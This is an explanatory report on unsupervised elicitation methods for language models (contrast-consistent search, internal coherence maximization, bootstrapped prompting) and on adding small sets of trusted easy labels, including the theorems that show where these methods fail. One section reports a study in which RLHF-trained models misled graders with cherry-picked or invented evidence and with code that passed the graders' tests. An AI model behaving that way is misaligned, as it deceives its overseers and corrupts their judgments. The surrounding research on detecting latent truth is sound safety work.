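# Combining unsupervised consistency methods with a small set of trusted easy labels

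## The problem: unlabeled hard tasks and a few trustworthy easy answers

Unsupervised elicitation aims to get a language model to apply what it already knows to a task, using only examples without answers. AI safety researchers study it for tasks so difficult that people cannot supply reliable answers to train on. The methods search for a set of labels, or a pattern in the model's internal computation, that is internally consistent, on the theory that the truth is consistent. False answers can also be consistent with one another, so the search may find the wrong ones. One proposed remedy is to add a small set of much easier questions with trusted answers that anyone can check. A *combined method* uses both the unlabeled hard questions and the labeled easy ones.

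### The setup

Suppose a language model has written thousands of solutions to math problems so advanced that graders cannot tell a sound solution from a plausible wrong one. The same graders can easily judge claims like "51 is larger than 48". They can produce as many correct labels for such claims as anyone wants, but none that they would trust for the solutions.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) defines this situation precisely by assuming three resources. The first is a pretrained language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). It has not yet gone through post-training, in which developers use human demonstrations and ratings to turn the model into an assistant. The second is the *hard set*, which consists of unlabeled examples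 of the task itself, such as the math solutions in the running example. The third is the *easy set*, which consists of labeled examples of a significantly easier task, such as the comparisons in the running example. A method may use only these resources during training. It gets no information about which distracting features the hard set contains, what share of the solutions is correct, or whether every item has an objectively right answer.

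Researchers can't test a method on hard problems that have no known answers, because they couldn't tell whether it had worked. Instead, they take a task with known answers, hide the answers from the method, and use them to score it on held-out examples. For math, the usual stand-in is GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) turned it into a grading task. In one item, Arnel has ten boxes with the same number of pencils in each. The candidate solution multiplies 5 by 8 to get the 40 pencils he shared with his friends, adds 10, divides the 50 by the ten boxes and answers 5. The model then has to complete the sentence "I think this Claim is" with "True" or "False". Most adults could check that solution, so the problems are only treated as hard, and applying the results to problems that really are beyond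 people takes a further inference.

For the easy task, Canavan and colleagues use statements that Marks and Tegmark (2023) wrote for *The Geometry of Truth*, a study of how models represent true and false sentences. Each has the form "x is larger than y", with the numbers spelled out, as in "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" (false). The 45 numbers run from fifty-one to ninety-nine, excluding multiples of ten, and give 1,980 ordered pairs. Each pair appears in both orders, so half of the statements are true. A few lines of code can label them all without error.

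### Why human labels on the hard items may mislead

People could also label the hard items as best they can, in the hope that their mistakes average out, but they may make many. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites specialized physics problems with objective answers on which PhD holders and PhD students err as much as 40% of the time. Labels can also be consistent but wrong. When Wen and colleagues asked five annotators to guess which of two blog posts a man had written, the annotators never contradicted themselves but were right on only 60% of the test pairs. A language model that learned from ground-truth answers reached 80%.

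The more serious worry is that graders' mistakes lean towards accepting wrong answers. Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the language model learns to produce outputs that score well. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured how this training affects graders' error rates. Graders had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. Before the models were trained this way, graders misjudged 41% to 43% of the answers, where coin flips would have given 50%, and 31.3% of the programs. Afterwards they misjudged 48.2% or 58.5% of the answers, depending on the reward, and 45.7% of the programs, although the models had hardly improved at either task.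 With one of the rewards, the share of wrong answers that graders accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The trained models cherry-picked or made up evidence, and wrote faulty programs that passed the graders' own tests.

The models were small and the graders were short on time. People with unlimited time do better, and the reference answers for the passages came from untimed panels. But extra time would help little on a task that no panel can do. A model trained on graders' labels for such a task may well learn what convinces the graders, and collecting more of these labels would only teach it this more precisely.

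### Why the model may still have the answer

Keeping track of what is true helps a network predict many kinds of text, so training may build some representation of truth into it, as Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) argue in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. The network's output, however, follows whatever the training objective rewarded. A model that imitates human writing will repeat common misconceptions, and a model that optimizes for human approval will produce errors that raters miss. *Latent knowledge* means what the internal state encodes about the right answer, whether or not the output agrees with it.

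In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the gap between the knowledge a model holds internally and the knowledge it expresses in its outputs. They put about 1,700 factual questions (who wrote a given book, who is married to whom) to three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They ranked the answers once by the model's output probabilities and once by a small classifier that reads its internal state. They measured knowledge as the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer ranked higher. The internal ranking scored higher for all three models, by a relative margin of 40% on average, though the margin was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. On 9% of the questions, it placed the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

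However, the classifier learned from about 2,000 labeled questions from the same source. The result shows that the model contains the information, but not that anyone could find it without labeled answers. It also concerns recall of facts, and judging a chain of reasoning may be different. Burns and colleagues add that every method of this kind requires a model that can evaluate whether the input is true and actually does so while processing it. If the model can't tell a good solution from a bad one either, these methods have nothing to elicit.

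### Getting a verdict: few-shot prompts and linear probes

The simplest way to get a verdict on a solution is to prompt the model. The researcher writes out the problem and the candidate solution, ends with "I think this claim is", and compares the probabilities the model assigns to "True" and "False" as the next token. Canavan and colleagues use the difference between the two log probabilities as a *truth score*. This is called zero-shot prompting if the prompt contains only the item being judged.

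Few-shot prompting places some labeled examples before a new, unlabeled item. For instance, the prompt might show one comparison followed by "True" and another followed by "False", then the comparison to be labeled. Because a pretrained model continues patterns, it tends to label the new item by whatever rule the examples appear to follow. This turns a handful of labels into a classifier without changing the model's weights. Hase and colleagues use eight or ten examples and report diminishing returns beyond that, while other researchers fill the whole prompt with examples.

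A *probe* bypasses the output. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents each token as a long list of numbers, the *activations*. One can think of the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If true statements tend to lie on one side of that space and false ones on the other, a single direction is enough to tell them apart, and a *linear probe* is a small classifier that uses such a direction. Its score for a statement x is

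s(x) = w · φ(x),

where φ(x) is the list of activations and w is a list of weights of the same length. Training sets w and leaves the language model alone. The usual procedure adjusts w step by step until the labeled true statements score high and the false ones low. Marks and Tegmark also describe a shortcut that needs no optimization: take the average activations of the true statements and subtract the average for the false ones. For grading, the probe often reads a *contrast pair*, the same item completed once with "yes" and once with "no", and the truth score is the difference between its two readings.

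### Accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of items on which the predicted label matches the *golden label*, the ground truth for the task. Computing it from scores requires a cutoff above which a score counts as "true", and the cutoff can be wrong even when the scores are informative. Suppose two correct solutions score 5 and 4, two incorrect ones score 3 and 1, and the cutoff is 0. All four are labeled "true", so accuracy is 50%, even though both correct solutions score higher than both incorrect ones.

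AUROC measures how well scores rank correct items above incorrect ones. It is the chance that a random correct item scores above a random incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1, as with the four solutions above. Gekhman and colleagues' measure of knowledge applies much the same idea within a single question. AUROC is also less misleading than accuracy when most items have the same label. If 99 solutions in 100 are correct, a grader who marks everything as correct has an accuracy of 99% but an AUROC of 0.5.

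The golden labels are also flawed. For the GSM8K grading task, Wen, Ankner and colleagues had another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compare each solution's intermediate steps with the dataset's reference steps. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found errors in GSM8K's reference reasoning that later benchmarks had inherited. These flaws are a reason to be somewhat suspicious of small differences between methods.

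### Easy labels, unlabeled data, or both

With these tools, the three resources allow three strategies. One is *easy-to-hard generalization*, in which a researcher trains on the easy set alone and relies on the result carrying over to hard tasks. Hase and colleagues conjecture that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has, in a way that does not depend on difficulty. The approach assumes no human labels on hard items. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) uses this assumption to distinguish it from weak-to-strong generalization, where such labels may exist but are unreliable.

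How far the result must generalize depends on what counts as easy. In Hase and colleagues' experiments with GSM8K, easy problems take two or three reasoning steps and hard ones take six to eleven, so the two sets differ in degree. Number comparisons and word problems are different kinds of task. Even a small change in wording can matter. In a 13-billion-parameter model, Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements separated along opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", so a probe trained on one kind would tend to get the other backwards. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the directions were aligned.

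The second strategy uses the hard set alone. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe to give opposite and confident answers to the two halves of a contrast pair, and internal coherence maximization (ICM) looks for labels that the model can predict from one another. Both work directly on the hard task, so they don't have to generalize from an easier one. But they find whatever distinction stands out, which may not be correctness. In one of Canavan and colleagues' tests, each math problem comes with a remark that a professor gave a certain answer. Labeling solutions by whether they agree with the professor is coherent, and there is no answer key to rule it out.

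Canavan and colleagues argue that the two sources complement each other, because unlabeled data brings out the concepts that stand out in the task and easy labels exclude the irrelevant ones. For example, the unlabeled solutions might yield three candidate ways of sorting them, by correctness, by agreement with the professor and by length. Of these, only correctness should separate the comparisons "51 is larger than 48" and "48 is larger than 51", which involve no professor and are equally long. In a forum post on the same work, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues list two ways to combine the sources. One finds candidates in the unlabeled data and uses the easy labels to choose among them, as in the example. The other trains a single probe on both sets at once.

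This setup resembles semi-supervised learning, a long-established branch of machine learning in which a model trains on a small labeled set and a large unlabeled one together. In semi-supervised learning the two sets normally differ only in size, but here the labeled items are also easier, so the labels do not come from the hard tasks that matter.

The argument holds only if correctness is among the candidates and the same internal feature represents both whether a number comparison is true and whether a solution to a word problem is sound. Neither condition is guaranteed. The rest of this report is about whether the combination works and whether it beats using easy labels or unlabeled data alone.

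## How contrast-consistent search and internal coherence maximization work

CCS and ICM both start from a pretrained model and a set of unlabeled items. CCS uses the model's activations to produce a probe that can score new items, while ICM uses the model's predictions to label every item in the set. Researchers can then use those labels in few-shot prompts or to fine-tune the model. Each method has a related method that takes less compute. For CCS, it is a probe that needs no iterative training, and for ICM, it is a few rounds of ordinary few-shot prompting.

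### Building and normalizing contrast pairs

Burns and colleagues built CCS on the fact that exactly one answer to a clear-cut yes-or-no question is right. If "yes" is right with probability 0.8, "no" is right with probability 0.2. CCS searches the activations for a direction whose readings follow this rule across the hard set.

CCS needs a contrast pair for every question. In one example from the CCS paper, the prompt asks whether the sentiment of the movie review "I loved this movie" is positive or negative. The first half of the pair ends in "positive" and the second in "negative", and the researcher doesn't need to know which half is true. The researcher runs both halves through the model and records the last token's activations at one chosen layer, written φ(x⁺) for the first half and φ(x⁻) for the second.

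The halves differ in truth, but they also end in different words, and the difference in wording probably accounts for most of the gap between their activations. A method that looked for whatever separates the halves would find the direction for "positive" versus "negative" and learn nothing about the reviews. CCS therefore computes the average activations μ⁺ of all the first halves and μ⁻ of all the second halves, and subtracts each from its own group:

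φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺ and φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻.

For example, if each activation were a single number, two questions might have "yes" activations of 11 and 9 and "no" activations of 1 and 3. "Yes" is far above "no" on both questions, mostly because of the word itself. Subtracting the group averages, 10 for "yes" and 2 for "no", removes the word's contribution. The first question then has +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", and the second has −1 and +1. The order of "yes" and "no" is now opposite for the two questions, as it should be if the answer to one is "yes" and to the other "no". Burns and colleagues also rescale the activations but don't consider this essential.

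The subtraction relies on the hard set containing both correct and incorrect items. If every item were correct, every "yes" half would be true and every "no" half false. The two averages would then differ by truth as well as by the words "yes" and "no", and subtracting them would remove both differences. Burns and colleagues balanced the labels in their datasets, which nobody can do on a task without known answers.

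### The CCS loss

The probe turns the normalized activations into a number between 0 and 1:

p(x) = σ(θ · φ̃(x) + b).

Here θ is a list of weights, b is one more adjustable number, and σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. CCS treats the result as the probability that the statement x is true. It has no labels to train on and uses two penalties instead. The consistency loss for one pair is

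L_consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²,

which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every statement meets this condition perfectly and carries no information. Such an outcome, which scores well on the objective without tracking the truth, is a *degenerate solution*. To exclude it, CCS adds a confidence loss,

L_confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²,

which is small only if at least one half of the pair has a probability near zero. The full CCS loss is the sum of the two, averaged over all pairs. For a single pair, it works out as follows.

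| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last row shows why the confidence loss must be combined with the consistency loss. A probe that labels every statement false has zero confidence loss.

Training starts from a random direction and adjusts θ and b in small steps, for 1,000 passes over the data. Burns and colleagues repeat this ten times from different starting points and keep the run with the lowest loss, a choice that requires no labels. To answer a question, CCS averages its two estimates of the probability of "yes",

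p̃ = ½ [p(x⁺) + (1 − p(x⁻))],

and compares the result with 0.5. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2, for example, give 0.85 and the answer "yes".

The loss is the same whether the probe gives a statement 0.9 and its negation 0.1 or the reverse. It therefore can't distinguish a probe that detects truth from one that detects falsehood, and something else must determine which one the training has found. Burns and colleagues describe a way to do this without labels. If the probe places two statements on opposite sides, one of them must be false, so joining them with "and" produces a false statement. The side where the probe places this combined statement is the false side. In their experiments, however, they used labels to evaluate both readings and reported the more accurate one. Canavan and colleagues also used labels, choosing the sign with the higher AUROC.

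### What the trained probe responds to

It would be natural to picture true statements in one region of the activation space, false ones in another, and CCS finding the boundary between them. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, show that the method doesn't need this. The averaged estimate p̃ exceeds 0.5 exactly when p(x⁺) is larger than p(x⁻). The sigmoid always increases and b is the same for both halves, so the condition reduces to

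θ · (φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻)) > 0.

The verdict depends only on which half gets the higher output. If the "yes" half gets 0.7 and the "no" half gets 0.6, the answer is "yes", even though both lie on the same side of the probe's boundary. According to *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025), the loss favors placing the two halves on opposite sides of a boundary and equally far from it. But training only has to come close to this arrangement, and Fry and colleagues give an example from the small model T5-base in which the boundary does not cleanly separate true statements from false ones.

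They also advise against reading the outputs as probabilities. They trained CCS probes on two parts of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model: the encoder, which processes the input, and the decoder, which generates the answer. On one dataset, the encoder probe produced much more extreme outputs than the decoder probe but was right on 52.3% of the questions, compared with 97.8% for the decoder probe. A score near 1 may therefore reflect the training pressure towards extreme values, which matters for any plan to use CCS scores to find items the model can't judge.

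The exact loss formula may also matter less than the paired data. Fry and colleagues replaced the CCS loss with a simpler one that rewards a large gap between the halves of each pair and penalizes pairs whose midpoint is far from zero. With one setting, it found directions similar to those of CCS. The average cosine similarity was 0.63, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones, compared with 0.78 between separate CCS runs. Other losses found quite different directions and were about as accurate. They conclude that CCS succeeds because the pairs reveal the displacement from one answer to the other. Their loss is not a fully unsupervised replacement, since they used labels to choose its setting.

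### The principal-component probe

If the displacement matters most, one can take the difference of the normalized activations, φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻), for each pair and find the direction along which these differences vary the most. Principal component analysis (PCA) computes this direction, called the first principal component, without gradual training. Items whose differences are positive along this direction form one group, and items whose differences are negative form the other. In the two-question example, the differences are +2 and −2, so the questions fall into different groups.

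The reasoning behind this probe is that the two halves of a normalized pair are nearly identical except that one is true and the other false, so truth should be the main source of variation in the differences. A standard identity makes the preference more precise. Write A for the reading of the "yes" half along some direction and B for the reading of the "no" half. Then

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

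The probe finds directions along which both readings vary widely across items and one rises as the other falls. A question's topic gives the same reading in both halves, so it cancels in the difference. The covariance term has a similar effect to the consistency loss, and the variance terms favor features that are large in the activations.

Variance is a questionable guide, however. Burns and colleagues point out that one could change which direction has the greatest variance, without changing the model's behavior, by stretching a direction in one layer and shrinking it again in the next. They therefore tried a variant that looks for two tight clusters by minimizing the sum of the variances within the negative and positive groups, divided by the total variance. Stretching a direction multiplies the top and bottom of this ratio equally, so the ratio doesn't change.

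### The ICM objective

CCS reduces a loss by adjusting a few thousand weights. ICM chooses among whole sets of labels, using the language model to score each set. Wen and colleagues define the score in two parts.

The main part is *mutual predictability*. Write D for the labeled set, xᵢ for an item and yᵢ for its current label. The researcher puts all the other items with their labels into a few-shot prompt, adds xᵢ at the end, and reads off the probability that the model gives to yᵢ. Doing this for every item and adding up the logarithms gives

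predictability(D) = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labeled items).

Each term is at most zero and becomes more negative as the model gives the label a lower probability. If the model gives probability 0.9 to each of 100 labels, the sum is about −10.5. If it can find no pattern in the labels and gives each 0.5, the sum is about −69. A high score means that the model predicts the labels as if they all followed one rule.

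The rule may be trivial. After a hundred items marked "True", a pretrained model will predict "True" for the next one with near certainty, whatever the item is, so labeling everything "True" scores very well. ICM therefore subtracts a count of contradictions,

inconsistency(D) = Σᵢ Σⱼ c(xᵢ, yᵢ, xⱼ, yⱼ),

where c is 1 if the labels of the two items contradict each other and 0 otherwise. The rules are deliberately simple. For math, two solutions with different final answers can't both be true. For comparisons, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true. The overall score is

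U(D) = α · predictability(D) − inconsistency(D),

where α sets the balance between the parts.

The appendix to the ICM paper illustrates the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Unit tests are small automatic checks on a program, and hacking them means passing them without solving the task. Four statements can be labeled true or false in sixteen ways, but only four of these are consistent, because statements 1 and 2 must have opposite labels, as must 3 and 4. Two of the four favor honesty in one pair and cheating in the other, so the label in one pair is a poor guide to the label in the other. The other two are the correct labeling (False, True, False, True) and its mirror image (True, False,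 True, False), which also follows a single rule, "the worse conduct is the more harmless". ICM scores the correct labeling higher only because the model learned what "harmless" means in pretraining, so this preference is only as reliable as the model's grasp of the concept named in the prompt. The CCS loss does not distinguish between the correct labeling and its mirror image.

### Searching for the labels

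With a thousand items there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of labels, so nobody can score them all. ICM builds up a good set one label at a time:

1. Choose K = 8 items at random, give them random labels, and repair any contradictions.
2. Draw an item. Items that already have a label can come up again, and unlabeled items that share a consistency rule with a labeled one are about 100 times as likely to come up as others.
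3. Give the item whichever label the model finds most probable in view of all the other labels.
4. Repair contradictions. For a contradictory pair, try every consistent combination of the two labels and keep the one with the highest U.
5. Compare the new U with the old one. If it rose, keep the change. If it fell, keep the change with a probability that depends on the size of the fall and on how long the search has run.

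The search starts with eight random labels because the model is close to guessing without examples, and even randomly labeled ones show it what the task and the answers look like. Starting with labels for the entire set, whether random or from zero-shot prompting, often left the search stuck with poor labels. Eight are few enough for later steps to overturn.

The repair step is necessary because U does little to discourage contradictions. The double sum counts each contradictory pair twice, so a contradiction lowers U by 2 points. At Wen and colleagues' starting value of α = 50, a drop in one label's probability from 0.90 to 0.865 lowers U just as much. This fits their observation that maximizing U alone left many contradictions in place. Repair also protects correct labels added late. If a new label contradicts an old wrong one, the algorithm tries changing the old one before it measures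 U.

The last step comes from simulated annealing, a search technique that tolerates some backward moves early on to avoid settling on the first decent solution. ICM keeps a change that lowers the score by an amount Δ (a negative number) with probability exp(Δ/T). The "temperature" T falls as the search proceeds. At iteration n it is 10 / (1 + 0.99 ln n), with a floor of 0.01. Suppose the model gives a new label probability 0.9 and the label leaves the others as predictable as before. With α = 50, the label's own negative term still lowers the score by about 5.3. The algorithm would keep this label 59% of the time at the first iteration and about 2% of the time at the 500th. Late in the search, a new label generally stays only if it makes other labels easier to predict. A larger α makes each drop in the score larger, so the search rejects more changes. When the search becomes too slow, Wen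 and colleagues lower α to 30 or 20, judging by the search's speed and not by any labels.

In a trial with 128 items, the algorithm needed between 2.0 iterations per label (for comparing chatbot responses) and 3.9 (for grading math solutions). Each iteration takes a lot of computation. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues note in a follow-up forum post that measuring mutual predictability takes one run of the model for every item labeled so far. The total computation therefore grows with the square of the number of items. Labeling 256 items with a 70-billion-parameter model took them hours on four high-end graphics processors.

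### Replacing prompts with fine-tuning

Prompt length also limits ICM, since all the labeled examples must fit in the prompt and a single example of chatbot training data can run to thousands of tokens. Wen and colleagues therefore wrote a second version, in which the model learns from the other labels through fine-tuning. Doing this exactly would require a separate fine-tuned model for each item, trained on all the other labels. They approximate it with *folds*, a standard way to test a model on data it has not seen.

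The scalable version first labels the whole set with zero-shot predictions. It then splits the set at random into F folds, keeping items that could contradict each other in the same fold. For each fold, it fine-tunes a copy of the model on the labels in all the other folds and relabels the fold with that copy. With 5,000 items and ten folds, each copy trains on 4,500 labels and relabels the remaining 500. The algorithm then applies a simpler consistency fix, keeping the label the model is most confident about in each group of related items and changing the others to agree with it. Finally, it merges the folds, fine-tunes the model on the updated labels, and starts another round with a new random split.

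One round takes F fine-tuning runs, which can run in parallel, plus one more at the end. This version no longer computes U or rejects any change, so it loses the original search's guard against bad moves. It also starts from a complete set of zero-shot labels, which the original search avoided because doing so often led to poor results. Wen and colleagues used this version to train a reward model, which scores outputs during reinforcement learning, for a Claude 4 Sonnet assistant.

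### Bootstrapped few-shot prompting

Shrivastava and colleagues asked which parts of ICM are responsible for its results, and broke it down into five: showing the model examples at all, feeding its predictions back as examples, starting with the predictions it is most confident of, enforcing consistency, and optimizing mutual predictability. *Bootstrapped few-shot prompting* keeps the feedback and omits the rest of the search. It works as follows:

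1. Take a random part of the hard set and get zero-shot predictions for it.
2. Draw eight of these predictions, four "True" and four "False", and use them as the examples in prompts that label a second random part.
3. Draw 128 of the new predictions, again half and half, and use them as the examples in the final prompts.

In their tests, more rounds or more examples improved accuracy by at most one or two percentage points. Running time grows in proportion to the number of items, and labeling 1,000 of them took about 40 minutes with the same large model. The even split between "True" and "False" also prevents the prompt from filling up with a single label, the degenerate solution that ICM needs its consistency rules to block. Like the mean subtraction in CCS, the even split suits a hard set in which the two kinds of items are about equally common.

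A consistent variant applies ICM's logical rules between rounds. For each math problem, it finds the solution with the highest truth score. If that score is above zero, it marks that solution and every other solution with the same final answer "True" and the rest "False". A confident variant chooses its examples from the 64 "True" and 64 "False" predictions with the highest confidence out of 512.

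None of these variants computes mutual predictability, but they probably increase it. Each new label is likely under the model given the earlier labels, so labels that fit together accumulate. After the follow-up experiments, a researcher who had praised ICM in the forum discussion of Wen and colleagues' paper added that he had become more skeptical that ICM works because it directly optimizes mutual predictability.

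### Confidence and consistency without truth

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) treats the prompting methods as versions of a single search. It defines the coherence of a set of labels as the logarithm of their joint probability, which is the probability of the first label, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Bootstrapping approximately maximizes coherence. ICM maximizes a two-way variant, in which each label's probability depends on all the other labels, not only the earlier ones.

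ICM's score behaves differently from joint probability when two opposite labelings are both internally consistent. Suppose there are two items, and the model gives probability 0.6 to both being true, 0.3 to both being false and 0.05 to each mixed case. By joint probability, "both true" scores twice as high as "both false". ICM multiplies the probability of each label given the other, which comes to 0.85 for "both true" and 0.73 for "both false". ICM's preference for "both true" is much weaker because its score depends mostly on how well each label predicts the other, and hardly on how plausible the pair is as a whole. Qiu and colleagues note that philosophers worry about the same circularity when they debate whether beliefs can justify one another.

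The probing methods are closely related to these searches. A researcher can apply the idea of ICM to activations by looking for the consistent set of labels with the lowest cross-validation error, where a probe is trained on some of the labels and tested on the rest. Such labels divide the activations into two groups with a wide gap between them. Shrivastava and colleagues observe that this is a search for the largest margin, and that the confidence loss in CCS does the same by pushing the two halves of a pair apart.

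*How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) describes the CCS loss as a measure of incoherence plus a measure of indecisiveness, and proposes extending the incoherence measure to more of the laws of probability. A probe would then have to give consistent probabilities to "A", "B", "A and B" and "A or B", not only to a statement and its negation, which would exclude more labelings. The indecisiveness term is harder to defend as a rule of good reasoning, because it penalizes a probe for giving a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, which is perfectly coherent.

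All these methods favor labelings that are confident and free of contradiction, but their objectives don't refer to truth. The CCS loss depends only on the probe's two outputs, the principal-component probe uses only variance, and ICM uses only the model's predictions and a list of forbidden combinations. In the math problems where a professor endorses one answer, a probe could give 0.9 to the half of each pair that agrees with the professor and 0.1 to the other half. Its CCS loss would be 0.01 per pair, the same as for an equally confident probe that tracks correctness. Any connection to the truth has to come from the prompt's wording and what is salient in the pretrained model.

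## What consistency leaves undetermined, and which gaps easy labels can close

Because the objectives of CCS and ICM don't refer to truth, four kinds of degenerate solution can arise: answering 0.5 to everything, giving every item the same label, reversing the correct labeling, and following a consistent feature other than truth. The design of the methods mostly excludes the constant answers, and a single trusted label can correct a reversal. Other consistent features are harder to exclude, because easy labels rule out only some of them.

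### Answering 0.5 to everything

The confidence loss in CCS gives a constant answer of 0.5 a loss of 0.25. Another constant does slightly better. If the probe outputs the same number k for every statement, its loss is

(2k − 1)² + k² = 5k² − 4k + 1,

which is lowest at k = 0.4, where it equals 0.2. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, point out that this downward bias comes from the confidence loss, which rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. They use a symmetric version instead,

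L_confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺), 1 − p(x⁻)}²,

which makes 0.4 and 0.6 equally good constants. Under either version, the best constant has a loss 20 times that of a probe that answers 0.9 and 0.1. The problem doesn't arise for ICM, which has to label every item either "True" or "False".

### The same label for every item

A probe that gives every "yes" half a probability of 1 and every "no" half a probability of 0 has a CCS loss of zero, though it answers "yes" to every question and responds only to the last word of the prompt. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) lists this difference in wording as one of at least two directions that satisfy the loss, the other being knowledge. Subtracting the average of the "yes" halves from each "yes" half, and the average of the "no" halves from each "no" half, removes the wording difference. The differences between the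 halves then average to zero over the hard set, so their readings along any direction also average to zero and can't all be positive. The answers can still be very lopsided, since 99 readings of +1 and one of −99 also average to zero.

ICM relies on logical rules to exclude trivial labelings, such as marking every statement "True", but its score gives those rules too little weight. For example, suppose 100 statements form 50 contradictory pairs and α has its starting value of 50. If every statement is labeled "True" and the model gives each label a probability of 0.99, the predictability part of the score is about −50 and the contradictions subtract another 100, for a total of about −150. A contradiction-free labeling in which each label has a probability of 0.9 scores about −527. The trivial labeling scores much higher, so only the repair step excludes it.

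The repair step can enforce only the rules it has. The rule for comparisons requires the two labels in a pair to differ, which rules out giving every item the same label. The rule for math problems is weaker, because it allows two solutions with different final answers to both be false. Labeling every solution "False" therefore breaks no rule. A few easy labels, some true and some false, would count against this labeling, because it gets every true easy item wrong.

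### The reversed labeling

Like CCS, the principal-component probe doesn't show whether a high score means true or false, because a direction and its opposite capture equal variance. In a blog post on the method, the research group EleutherAI notes that labels can determine the sign. One label is enough if the probe never errs. If the probe classifies 85% of the easy items correctly with the right sign, a single label gives the wrong sign 15% of the time, a majority vote of five labels less than 3%, and a majority vote of 15 less than 0.1%.

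Burns and colleagues describe a conjunction method that needs no labels. It joins two statements from opposite sides with "and" and checks where the probe places the result. This works because swapping "true" and "false" everywhere would change the rule for "and" but not the rule for negation. A statement and its negation would still have opposite values after the swap. But a conjunction, which is normally true only if both parts are true, would be false only if both parts were false, which is the rule for "or".

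The workshop paper *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, 2023) used conjunctions in this way to make CCS fully unsupervised. The method needs a probe that works the same way on compound sentences as on simple ones, which is doubtful for some models. The forum post *ccs on compound sentences* reports about 500 evaluations in which CCS probes for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 were unlikely to transfer from simple sentences to compound ones, or the reverse. Probes for Llama 3 of the same size showed some transfer.

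Easy labels also depend on transfer from the easy items to the hard ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model that Marks and Tegmark studied, the truth directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" were opposite, so using one kind of comparison to set the sign of a probe for the other would have given it the wrong sign.

ICM usually scores the correct labeling above its mirror image, but this advantage can vanish. If the labels determine one another completely, each has probability 1 given the rest, so mutual predictability is zero for both the correct labeling and its reversal, however low a probability the model assigns to the reversal as a whole. A trusted label in the prompt would break the tie.

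### Two theorems about the CCS loss

Burns and colleagues motivated CCS by claiming that truth satisfies consistency properties that few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy. Farquhar and colleagues proved two theorems that count against this claim.

The first theorem starts from any rule h that assigns each question a 0 or a 1. The rule may be "the professor says yes" or "the question has an even number of letters". Define a probe by

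p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q).

The consistency loss is zero because the outputs add up to 1, and the confidence loss is zero because one of them is always 0. The averaged estimate is h(q), so the probe's answers follow the rule exactly. Every possible way of answering the questions therefore has a probe with the lowest possible loss, and there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to answer a thousand questions.

A sigmoid never quite reaches 0 or 1, so the first theorem describes a limit that real probes only approach. The second theorem covers probes with any outputs. Given a trained probe p and any target rule g, it constructs a new probe that keeps p's two outputs wherever p's verdict agrees with g and subtracts each output from 1 wherever it disagrees. Farquhar and colleagues write this step as a continuous version of "exclusive or". The new probe gives the same verdicts as g and has the same loss as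 p, provided the loss is the symmetric version.

Suppose the probe gives 0.8 to the "yes" half and 0.3 to the "no" half, so its answer is "yes". Replacing each output p with 1 − p gives 0.2 and 0.7, and the answer becomes "no". The consistency loss is 0.01 in both cases. The symmetric confidence loss is also unchanged at 0.2² = 0.04, because the smallest number among the outputs and their complements is 0.2 in both cases. The original confidence loss falls from 0.3² = 0.09 to 0.2² = 0.04, so under that loss the altered probe has the lower total loss.

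Neither theorem restricts what the probe can compute, but CCS trains a linear probe on activations. The theorems don't show that such a probe can express a given rule, or that training would find it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the result of training depends on the prompt, the optimization procedure and the model. They hold that no sound argument shows that these influences lead to knowledge. In their experiments, probes sometimes followed features planted in the prompts.

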